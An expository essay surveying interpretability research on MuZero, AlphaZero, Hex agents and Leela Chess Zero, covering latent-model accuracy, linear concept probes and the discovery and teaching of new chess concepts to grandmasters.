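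Guei and colleagues tried to make MuZero's imagined states visible by training a decoder alongside it. The decoder is a network that reconstructs the board or screen from a latent state. They did this for Gomoku, 9 × 9 Go, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. In the board games, the reconstructed stones were accurate for positions from late in training, but some were blurred or misplaced for positions from the earliest games, which the final network no longer encountered. Reconstructions were still good after a few imagined moves but blurry after 20.

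The Atari reconstructions were worse and deteriorated faster, especially beyond the five steps that training covers. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball was missing even from reconstructions of the current screen. The agent still averaged 359 points, against about 30 for the human reference player in Schrittwieser and colleagues' tables, and it's hard to see how it could do that without tracking the ball. Probably the latent state contains the ball's position and the decoder leaves the ball out because a few missing pixels hardly raise its error. Because the decoder is a separate trained network, something missing from its pictures may still be in the latent state.

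### How the model does on unfamiliar plans

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout. For many action sequences, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total reward the sequence earned in the real environment.

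For the agent's own behavior, the model's error was close to zero over short sequences but grew as the sequences lengthened to the 5 or 10 steps covered in training. So the model was not fully equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. Searching deeper in a model won't find a good strategy if the model's estimate of its value is too low.

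They also tested how well the model supports a search that doesn't favor familiar actions. They gave all actions equal priors and scored leaves by random play inside the model, without using the value head. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned priors, searching in the model improved on the policy head alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

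The policy head therefore has a second function in MuZero. Good priors reduce the number of simulations needed, as in AlphaZero, but they also keep the search among actions whose consequences the model predicts well. He et al. checked this in Cart Pole, where the model's error along the paths the search explored was smaller with the learned priors than with equal ones.

An earlier study, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), measured what search contributes to MuZero by removing it from different parts of the system. The eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, 9 × 9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the table, 0% is an untrained policy's score and 100% is the full system's score.

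| Where MuZero uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute training targets for the policy head | 68.5% |
| For both during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from search during training. In most of these tasks, a trained MuZero that follows its policy head without searching does nearly as well as the full system, though search remains important in Go and in Acrobot, one of the simulated robots. Without search, the value head affects the choice of action only indirectly, through its influence on the policy head during training.

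Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which examines all actions in turn regardless of their priors. Performance fell sharply, even when they gave the program the true simulator. In Sokoban, for instance, using five simulations to try each of the five actions once and pick the one with the highest value did much worse than following the policy head. They suspect that the value head makes large errors after actions that the policy head considers unlikely. If so, even with the correct rules, MuZero's value head would not be reliable on its own, because it has learned to score the situations that its policy leads to.

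These results come mostly from small networks and simple tasks, and the evidence from board games is better. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it matched AlphaZero, which has the exact rules. In Atari, its performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Similarly, Guei and colleagues found that more simulations made their agents stronger in Go and Gomoku, while in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

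Guei and colleagues explain the board-game results by arguing that the search averages out the model's errors. In Go, the value estimates along an imagined line were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the error of a 15- or 30-step average was much smaller than that of a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the estimates were always off in the same direction. They also argue that a search with a learned model can still converge on the best move, but only if the average error shrinks to zero. KataGo's misjudgement of rings did not average out, and Guei and colleagues measured errors only in games from MuZero's own training, where a mistake of that kind would rarely appear. They propose using decoded states to look for attacks on MuZero.

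### What an inspector loses

Suppose a search gives +0.6 to a line in which White captures the queen and Black replies, although Black has a winning attack. With AlphaZero, an inspector can set up the leaf position and ask a grandmaster or another program who is winning. If the answer is Black, the value head is wrong. With MuZero, the value head may have wrongly scored a latent state that represents the attack correctly, or the dynamics function may have produced the latent state of a harmless position, which the value head then scored correctly. Training does not separate these cases, because at imagined steps it only compares the combined output of $g$ and $f$ with the result.

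The latent states themselves have no fixed meaning either. Take any reversible transformation $\varphi$ of the latent vectors and define

$$h'(o) = \varphi(h(o)) \qquad g'(s,a) = \varphi\big(g(\varphi^{-1}(s),a)\big) \qquad f'(s) = f(\varphi^{-1}(s))$$

where $g'$ transforms only the next latent state and leaves the predicted reward as it was. The new model has different numbers in every latent state, but it gives the same priors, rewards and values for every sequence of actions, so the program plays the same moves. (MuZero also rescales its latent states to lie between 0 and 1, which restricts the choice of $\varphi$ but still allows, for example, reordering the numbers.) An inspector who learns what the 40th number means in one trained network has learned nothing about the 40th number in another.

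Replacing the objective is also harder in MuZero. In AlphaZero we could swap the value head for a function that counts pawns, because every leaf is a chess position. In MuZero each leaf is a latent state, which may not even record all the pawns, since training only has to preserve what helps to predict values, policies and rewards. We would first need to train a decoder or a new head. The new goal would also favor moves that the old policy rarely played, and He and colleagues found that the model was least accurate for sequences of such moves.

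The list of actions that leads to each imagined state stays readable. If the inspector has a simulator of the real game, they can play those actions out, encode the resulting position with $h$, and compare its value with that of the imagined state. A large difference suggests a fault in the dynamics function. If the two values agree but are both wrong, the fault is more likely to lie in the value head or in the way $h$ encodes the position. Guei and colleagues make the same comparison to measure how the model's errors grow with depth. The comparison works well for chess, where AlphaZero could have used the same simulator for its search. But MuZero was designed for tasks without a simulator, where the inspector could find out where a plan leads only by carrying it out.

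## What probes find behind AlphaZero's value estimates

AlphaZero's value head scores real chess positions, whereas MuZero's scores latent states with no fixed meaning. Researchers can therefore compute familiar facts about a position AlphaZero scores, such as how exposed each king is, and check whether the network computes them too. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this for more than 200 concepts. They studied whether a simple formula can recover human concepts from the activations in the torso. They also studied how far those concepts account for the value head's output, which is a separate question but easy to confuse with the first.

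### Training the probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 (2016), including its total score and its scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves. Many of these are yes/no questions, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen.

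The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase database. For a typical concept, they computed the correct values for 100,000 positions and recorded the 16,384 activations after each block of the torso. They then fitted a linear probe, $g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

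(plus a similar small penalty on $b$). The first term is the mean squared difference between the probe's output and the correct value $c_n$. The second makes most weights zero, because a formula with 16,384 free weights could otherwise fit chance patterns. For yes/no concepts, the probe turns its weighted sum into a probability. AlphaZero's parameters stay fixed.

The score of a probe is its $r^2$ on 30,000 positions that played no part in the fit:

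$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m))^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean $\bar c$ scores 0. For yes/no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

Some concepts are easy to predict without training the network, so McGrath and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the raw input planes and on an untrained network as controls. They trained other probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere. If a concept scores much higher in the trained network than in the input and the untrained network, training has produced a computation that makes the concept easier for a probe to predict.

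*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that no layer of a network contains more information about the input than the layer before it, so AlphaZero's later layers can't add information about the position. The placement of the pieces determines whether White can capture Black's queen, but a weighted sum of the input planes can't compute this because it depends on combinations, such as a bishop on the queen's diagonal with nothing in between. If a weighted sum of later activations can, earlier blocks have already computed those combinations.

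### Where concepts appear in the network

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every block at many stages of a one-million-step training run. At first, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score. Their $r^2$ began to rise after 16,000 steps. At 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 from block 10 onwards, and at 128,000 steps it levelled off. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means that the typical error is half the standard deviation of the scores, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.75} = 0.5$. If that standard deviation were two pawns, the probe would typically be wrong by one pawn.

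Concepts that involve attacks become easier for probes to read over the first several blocks. Each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several of them to connect a bishop with a target at the far end of a diagonal. For one concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn, probe accuracy keeps improving through the whole torso. The network therefore seems to work out some consequences of unplayed moves.

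Other concepts don't follow this pattern. Probes could hardly recover some of them from any block. Many of these concern pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. In a well-trained network, Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops) are easiest to predict from an early block and much harder to predict from later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

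A second training run gave very similar probe results, but the policy head's move probabilities varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four training runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Experts consider the two replies about equally good, so we can infer little about playing strength from the split. But it suggests that networks with similar probe results can favor different moves.

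### Queen exchanges and the search around the evaluation

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most inaccurate, the worst 0.05% of the test set. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a score more favorable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. This was the first combination of concept, block and training stage they tried, and they had not tuned the cutoff.

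Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it puts White a queen behind, although material will be level again after the next move. This doesn't matter in Stockfish, because its search follows a sequence of captures further before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, and the value head then has to score that position. McGrath and colleagues think the network itself therefore has to account for the recapture. Training would probably have the same effect even if the searches didn't differ in this way, because the training games include many half-finished exchanges.

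Stockfish's formula, read on its own, appears to misjudge every queen exchange, but the program as a whole handles them well. An inspector who treated the formula as the correct answer would also count 12 errors by AlphaZero's network in cases where the network was probably right. However, these 12 cases come from a probe on block 10. The value head presumably accounts for the recapture too, but confirming that would require looking at its output.

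### From concepts to the value head's output

The $r^2$ of 0.75 measures how well the activations predict Stockfish's score. It does not mean that human concepts explain three quarters of what the value head does. If a torso computed two unrelated numbers, one of them equal to Stockfish's score, and the value head used only the other, the probe would reach an $r^2$ of 1 even though Stockfish's score would explain nothing about the value head.

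For the second question, McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate formula that starts from the concepts and predicts the value head's output $v$:

$$v \approx \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ lists the concept values for a position. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to +1 and is also the last step in the value head.

In the first version, $\mathbf{c}$ contains only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn, about 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) had earlier estimated piece values from the results of 10,000 AlphaZero games. The newer estimate comes from the value head, so in principle one can compare how much a piece adds to the head's estimate with how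 much it contributes to actual results.

The second version uses six of Stockfish's scores, rescaled to make their weights comparable. Material becomes important first. King safety, threats and mobility gain substantial weight from about 32,000 steps. Space, which counts safe squares in the centre, gets a comparatively low weight, and imbalance gets almost none. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues add results from three training runs. In these runs, the weights for material and space already differ reliably from zero at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility do so after 8,000 steps but stay small until 32,000.

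Kramnik reached a similar account by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw any of these results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. After that, he saw the main improvement in king safety, especially in judging which attacks would succeed. This evidence comes from play, so it doesn't depend on the choice of regression, but the policy head and the search also influence play.

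McGrath and colleagues tested the formula on 30,000 further positions, but in the preprint and the main text of the journal article they don't report how closely it matched the value head's output. Readers can't infer this from the weights alone. In the earlier example, White has won the queen for a rook and a pawn but exposed its own king. If an extra pawn has a weight of 0.2 and the other weights follow conventional piece values, White is three pawns ahead and the formula gives tanh(0.6) = 0.54. That is close to the output of a value head that overrates such positions at +0.6, but 1.14 away from that of one that correctly rates them at −0.6.

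If such positions are rare in the sample, both value heads will yield nearly the same weights. The fitting method makes this more likely. McGrath and colleagues minimized absolute error because minimizing squared error systematically underestimated the piece weights. Absolute error is less sensitive to a few large deviations, so it works well for describing how the value head usually scores material, but a gross mistake about an unusual type of position will barely affect the fitted weights.

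A large weight doesn't establish that the value head uses the concept separately either. Threats and material both have weight in the formula, yet a probe predicts Stockfish's scores for them less accurately from the later blocks. This could happen if the later blocks combine concepts. If the last block contained only the sum of material and king safety, a probe could not recover either one accurately, because a position with +5 and −2 would look the same as one with +3 and 0. But if the value head used that sum, the regression would still put weight on both.

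### Correlation, confounding and use

A successful probe may be detecting a feature that is only correlated with the concept. Suppose that, in human games, kings tend to be exposed when both queens are still on the board. A probe for king safety could then score well partly by detecting queens. Testing it on new positions from the same database would not reveal this, because the same correlation holds there. The probe's reliance on queens would show only in positions where the correlation fails, such as an endgame with queens on the board and both kings well protected.

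The usual remedy is to change the concept and see what else changes, which is difficult in chess. For example, if White could capture a black queen that is pinned to its king, moving the queen to safety would also put the king in check. Researchers could instead keep the position the same and alter the activations from which the probe reads the concept. But McGrath and colleagues warn that this may produce activations unlike those of any real position, and the later computations may then make no sense. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), a study of language models, adds that the part of a network that a probe identifies may always include correlated features, so intervening there can change several concepts at once.

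Low scores are also hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with one activation per square that is positive if the opponent's queen stands there and can be captured. All the information is present, but a sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the others. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) also notes the known result that the kind of penalty used to make probes sparse selects arbitrarily from a group of correlated features. The activations that a sparse probe uses to predict king safety may therefore not be the ones the network uses for it.

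How we phrase the concept also matters. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a network that receives only the sequence of moves in a game of Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. The study trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations, and compared them with probes that used only which player had placed a disc on each square and ignored the flips.

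| Description of each square | Accuracy without the network | Accuracy from the network's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8% | 74.5% |
| Own disc, opponent's disc or empty | 80.8% | 98.6% |

The probe's accuracy of 74.5% is slightly worse than that of a baseline that ignores the network. Yet the network does track the board almost perfectly in terms of "own" and "opponent's" discs. Some of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues could not recover from AlphaZero may likewise be present in a form they did not test. For concepts that a probe does recover, a comparison with a good baseline is more informative than an $r^2$ of 0.75 alone. McGrath and colleagues do compare their results with the raw input, but there is no agreed value of $r^2$ above which a network counts as representing a concept.

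A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. This matters for the dispute between Turner and Branwen, because if the network contained an accurate estimate of the result and the value head didn't use it, that would look more like a different goal than a false belief. Linear probes are a natural way to search for such an estimate. AlphaZero's value head is not much more complicated than a probe, with one small convolution and one weighted sum followed by tanh. If a probe on the last block predicted the results of queen-grabbing positions much better than the value head does, the head would be leaving out information it could easily have used.

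McGrath and colleagues did not run this test. Their probes predicted Stockfish's score, which is wrong about many positions. The test would need positions with reliable results, including types that are rare in self-play.

### Presence and use in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AlphaZero-style program uses the concepts that probes find in it. The program played Hex on a 9 × 9 board, where one player tries to connect the top and bottom and the other the left and right. Hex players know many useful patterns. The simplest is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the owner can connect the stones by taking the other.

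For each of nine such concepts, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes on every layer. As a control, they moved each cell to a fixed random place and trained more probes on these scrambled boards, which contain the same information but whose patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The difference in accuracy between the two sets of probes shows how much the network has specialized in real patterns.

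Another 100 boards per concept tested whether the program used the concept in play. Each board was built so that the program wins if it responds correctly and loses otherwise. In the test for the bridge, the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two cells, and the program has to play in the other. By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all seven patterns that help a player connect or block, and probes could also detect these patterns.

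With search, the program began to pass the tests about halfway through training, before the policy head could pass them on its own and before the probes improved. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first and that the network learns them by imitating the search. Halfway through training, someone who examined only the network would have concluded that the program had not learned about bridges, although it was already using them to win games.

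The other two concepts concern cells that a player should not fill. A dead cell, for example, can't affect the result whichever player takes it. Even after training, the program made such pointless moves in 25% of the tests. Its training loss doesn't reward faster wins, so training doesn't discourage these moves once the program is winning, and they don't necessarily show a gap in its knowledge. In one position with a guaranteed win, the program valued every available move above 0.99, and it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

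A failed test of behavior can therefore mean either that the program doesn't recognize a pattern or that the pattern has no bearing on its objective. Lovering and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their other tests by making the outcome of the game depend on the correct reply. When they left the program other ways to win, it passed less often.

The study still does not connect the two kinds of test causally. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misplays the boards on which its network fails to register the pattern. All their winning tests also have the same structure, in which the program must stop an opponent who is about to complete a chain. A program that had learned only to block such chains could pass many of these tests without distinguishing a bridge from, say, a ladder, though the tested program's scores did differ somewhat between concepts.

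### Tracing features in Leela Chess Zero

More recent work uses Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with a design similar to AlphaZero's, and much of it concerns moves rather than values. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) analyzes Leela's policy network, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead inside a chess network.

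Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, come closer to the value head. They trained simpler replacement layers, which use only a few of many possible features at a time, to imitate each part of Leela's network. They then worked out what each feature responds to, rather than starting from a list of human concepts. Three chess players rated how consistently a feature responded to the same thing, from 1 to 5. The features from one type of replacement layer averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons.

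Two features in layer 14 track the predicted value:

| Proposed meaning | Activations that fit the meaning | Matching cases in which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Predicted value below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

These features confirm that the network marks very good and very bad positions before it produces its output. This is of limited use for verification because a feature that means "predicted value above 0.8" restates the output, and an inspector wants to know which properties of a position led to it.

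Lin and colleagues test which features cause the network to favor a move. They remove a feature from the network's computation and measure how much the move's probability changes, whereas probes only show correlations. In one position, White can checkmate with a queen move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They trace the low probability to features that give too much weight to defending around one of White's pawns. The same procedure could measure changes in the value estimate. An inspector could then find out which features raise the score of a position with an exposed king, and whether removing them also changes the scores of sound positions.

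### Familiar concepts and the remainder

McGrath and colleagues found many familiar human chess concepts in AlphaZero, in much the same places in two training runs. The importance of these concepts for the value head grew in an order that a world champion recognized from the games. It was not obvious in advance that human concepts would be there, since AlphaZero never saw a human game and its loss does not reward it for representing concepts such as king safety. The findings are encouraging for proposals such as Wentworth's, which need a network to contain concepts that people can recognize.

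The evidence is weaker for the later blocks, which matter most for the value estimate. Probe accuracy for most concepts stops rising around block 10, but the value head takes its input from block 20. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts describe only the earlier layers. They also used a method that needs no list of concepts to break the activations in each of the 20 blocks into 36 recurring patterns. Some of the 720 patterns were clear, such as one that counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square, but most of those in later blocks remain unexplained.

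AlphaZero's evaluation is presumably better than Stockfish's in many positions, so even a complete match with Stockfish's concepts would not be ideal. The part of AlphaZero's evaluation that human concepts don't explain should therefore include both superior judgement and mistakes, and a probe trained on Stockfish's score cannot separate the two. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches this unexplained part for concepts that human players lack.

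Mistakes are harder to find with probes, because someone has to define a concept before training a probe for it. KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups is an example. A probe for "endangered ring of stones" would be easy to train today and might show whether the network represents the danger. Before the attacks, nobody had a reason to test for that concept, and probes for standard Go concepts could have scored very well without revealing the mistake.

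## Concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not have

Probes for known concepts miss any that AlphaZero has and people don't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such concepts without defining them first, and then to teach them to four grandmasters. They published a revised version in PNAS in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. When AlphaZero's search rates one line of play above another, there may be a reason, so they look for a pattern in the network's activations that separates the two lines.

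### From two lines of play to a vector

Schut and colleagues represent a concept by a vector $\mathbf{v}$, which has one weight for each activation in a chosen layer. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations for a position, $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$ measures how strongly the concept is present there. To find $\mathbf{v}$, they run the search from a position and take the line it prefers. They also take an inferior line, one with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. If the two lines come out nearly equal, they drop the pair, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. Then they solve

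$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ steps into the preferred and the inferior line. Minimizing the sum of absolute weights, $\lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert_1$, sets most of them to zero. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. They also compare the preferred line with inferior lines that branch off from it a few moves later, which adds more inequalities.

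A vector of zeros would satisfy all of this trivially, so in practice the preferred line has to win by some margin. Suppose the margin is 2 and the layer has only three activations:

| | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Step 2 | (4, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, −2, −2) both reach the margin at both steps. The method picks (1, 0, 0) because its absolute weights sum to 1 rather than 4, so the "concept" is whatever the first activation responds to.

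A real layer can have 16,384 activations, while a pair of lines twenty steps long gives at most a few hundred inequalities. With so many weights to choose from, some vector will almost always satisfy the inequalities, whether or not AlphaZero represents anything like a concept. Finding a vector is therefore not evidence of a concept by itself, and the evidence has to come from other positions.

Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts people had already labelled, and report that it finds high-quality vectors for these from little data. New concepts have no labels, so they need a different test.

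### Where to look, and what to keep

Schut and colleagues looked for advanced concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. A 75-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61%, so the stronger version had learned something the weaker one had not, although it may not be right in every such position.

The researchers chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions from each set through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

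| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the torso) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the network's activations span 412 more directions for AlphaZero's games than for human games, about 5% more. The input ranks are almost the same, so the boards are no more varied. Schut and colleagues take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. But the network was trained on its own games, so it may have learned to draw finer distinctions among the kinds of positions that occur in them.

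They searched layers 19 and 23, then applied two filters. The first was teachability. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector also separates the preferred line from an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest whose policy head agreed with the teacher's on the best move in fewer than 20% of cases. They trained it on the teacher's move probabilities for some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

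For the concepts that passed, students that went through a small set of prototypes 50 times played the test positions as well as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. But these students also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions, so at least part of what they learned from the prototypes was general chess skill rather than a particular concept.

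The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in human games, then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games, and compare the errors. For example, human directions that cover only the first two coordinates would rebuild the vector (1, 0, 1) with an error of length 1, while AlphaZero directions that cover the first and third would rebuild it exactly. A concept passes if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every number of directions the team tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so of every 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

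"Novel" here means that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. An idea that grandmasters know could therefore count as novel if they rarely get to use it, for instance because their opponents avoid the positions that call for it.

Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero uses the vector. One could remove it from the activations, as Lin and colleagues did with features of Leela, and see whether AlphaZero still prefers the same line. The lack of such a test matters most for the value head, because its own layers showed almost no difference between the two sets of games, and a concept at the end of the torso may affect the policy head, the value head or neither.

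### A quiet queen move instead of a capture

In one published prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on the same side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to the first rank with Qc1, planning to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to improve its position, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

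The method requires the vector to score the positions after Qc1 higher than the corresponding positions after Rxh5. Schut and colleagues describe the concept, roughly, as dynamic piece maneuvers that span the board, and warn that any label oversimplifies. Other descriptions also fit this pair of lines. "Keep the queen on the first rank" may fit for several moves, and even "let Black keep its material" would fit until White captures something, because Rxh5 captures a piece or pawn and Qc1 doesn't. The second is an implausible reason for White's move, but only other prototypes can rule it out.

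So a strong player can understand the move quite well without knowing which concept the vector stands for, by following the plan and checking it against Black's replies. But to predict when AlphaZero will give up an attack for a similar regrouping, the player would need to know what the prototypes have in common.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or what the concept was called. Counting all three phases, each player looked at 36 to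 48 puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and the total rate nearly doubled. Results got better on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if every change is a whole number of puzzles, 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than two and a half times that minimum, so I think the improvement is probably real, but it is less certain than it would be if the published standard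 error were right.

The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is much less clear. The student networks had a control, the lessons on random positions, but Schut and colleagues report no control group of players. They acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, but consider this less likely because players of such strength look for these moves anyway. That is a fair point, but these players had missed three quarters of the puzzles before the lessons, so a hint about what kind of answer to expect could still have helped them.

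Even with four participants, the study could have separated the two explanations by teaching each grandmaster two concepts and then testing them on new puzzles for those two and two others. If they improved equally on all four, they would have learned how to approach AlphaZero's puzzles, whereas if they improved only on the two they had studied, they would have learned something specific to those concepts.

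A second useful change would be to include positions where the natural move is correct. A player who learned the rule "don't capture, regroup" from the Qc1 puzzle would do well on a test of similar prototypes but would go wrong wherever Rxh5 wins. A player who understood the concept should be able to tell these positions apart, and the published results don't show whether the grandmasters could.

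### What the puzzles have in common

For one concept, a grandmaster's score went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In one of the two first-phase puzzles that Schut and colleagues show, the grandmaster developed the bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it with a pawn move to h6. The two resulting positions, both with Black to move, differ only in the position of that pawn. On h6, it makes Black's king vulnerable, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

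In the other puzzle, White plays a quiet queen move, Qd2, which among other things prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king several moves later. The grandmaster called this pawn advance "not natural".

Both plans make sense once explained. Schut and colleagues suggest that the shared concept is using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but that would describe many good moves. They concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two examples have in common.

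They also tried to interpret the concept using a graph of its connections to known concepts, which links it to White's space and to recapturing material. From this, they infer that the plan gains space, particularly when White has little of it, and wins material back later. This helps only a little, because many ordinary plans do both.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" tentatively suggests that AlphaZero differs from people because people have learned which concepts matter in which positions, and these habits keep them from considering others. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material, for example, and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If that is right, much of what is new in AlphaZero consists of familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations. This would make its moves easier to explain afterwards but not much easier to predict, because predicting them depends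 on knowing how AlphaZero weighs one concept against another in the position at hand.

### Other ways to describe the difference between two lines

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the comparison of good and bad lines to Leela Chess Zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Poupart's dictionary has 2,048 features for 256-dimensional activations, and about 73 features are active at a time. The reconstruction has an $r^2$ of 0.81.

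To make the features describe differences between lines, Poupart divides them into two groups, $c$ and $d$, and adds the term

$$\lVert c^{+} - c^{-}\rVert_1 + \lVert d^{+}\odot d^{-}\rVert_1$$

to the training loss. The first part pushes the $c$ features to take the same values in the preferred and the inferior line, so that they describe what the lines share. In the second part, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which penalizes any $d$ feature that is active in both lines. The $d$ features should therefore describe what is special about one of them. Unlike the method of Schut and colleagues, this produces a whole dictionary at once, so a plan can involve several concepts.

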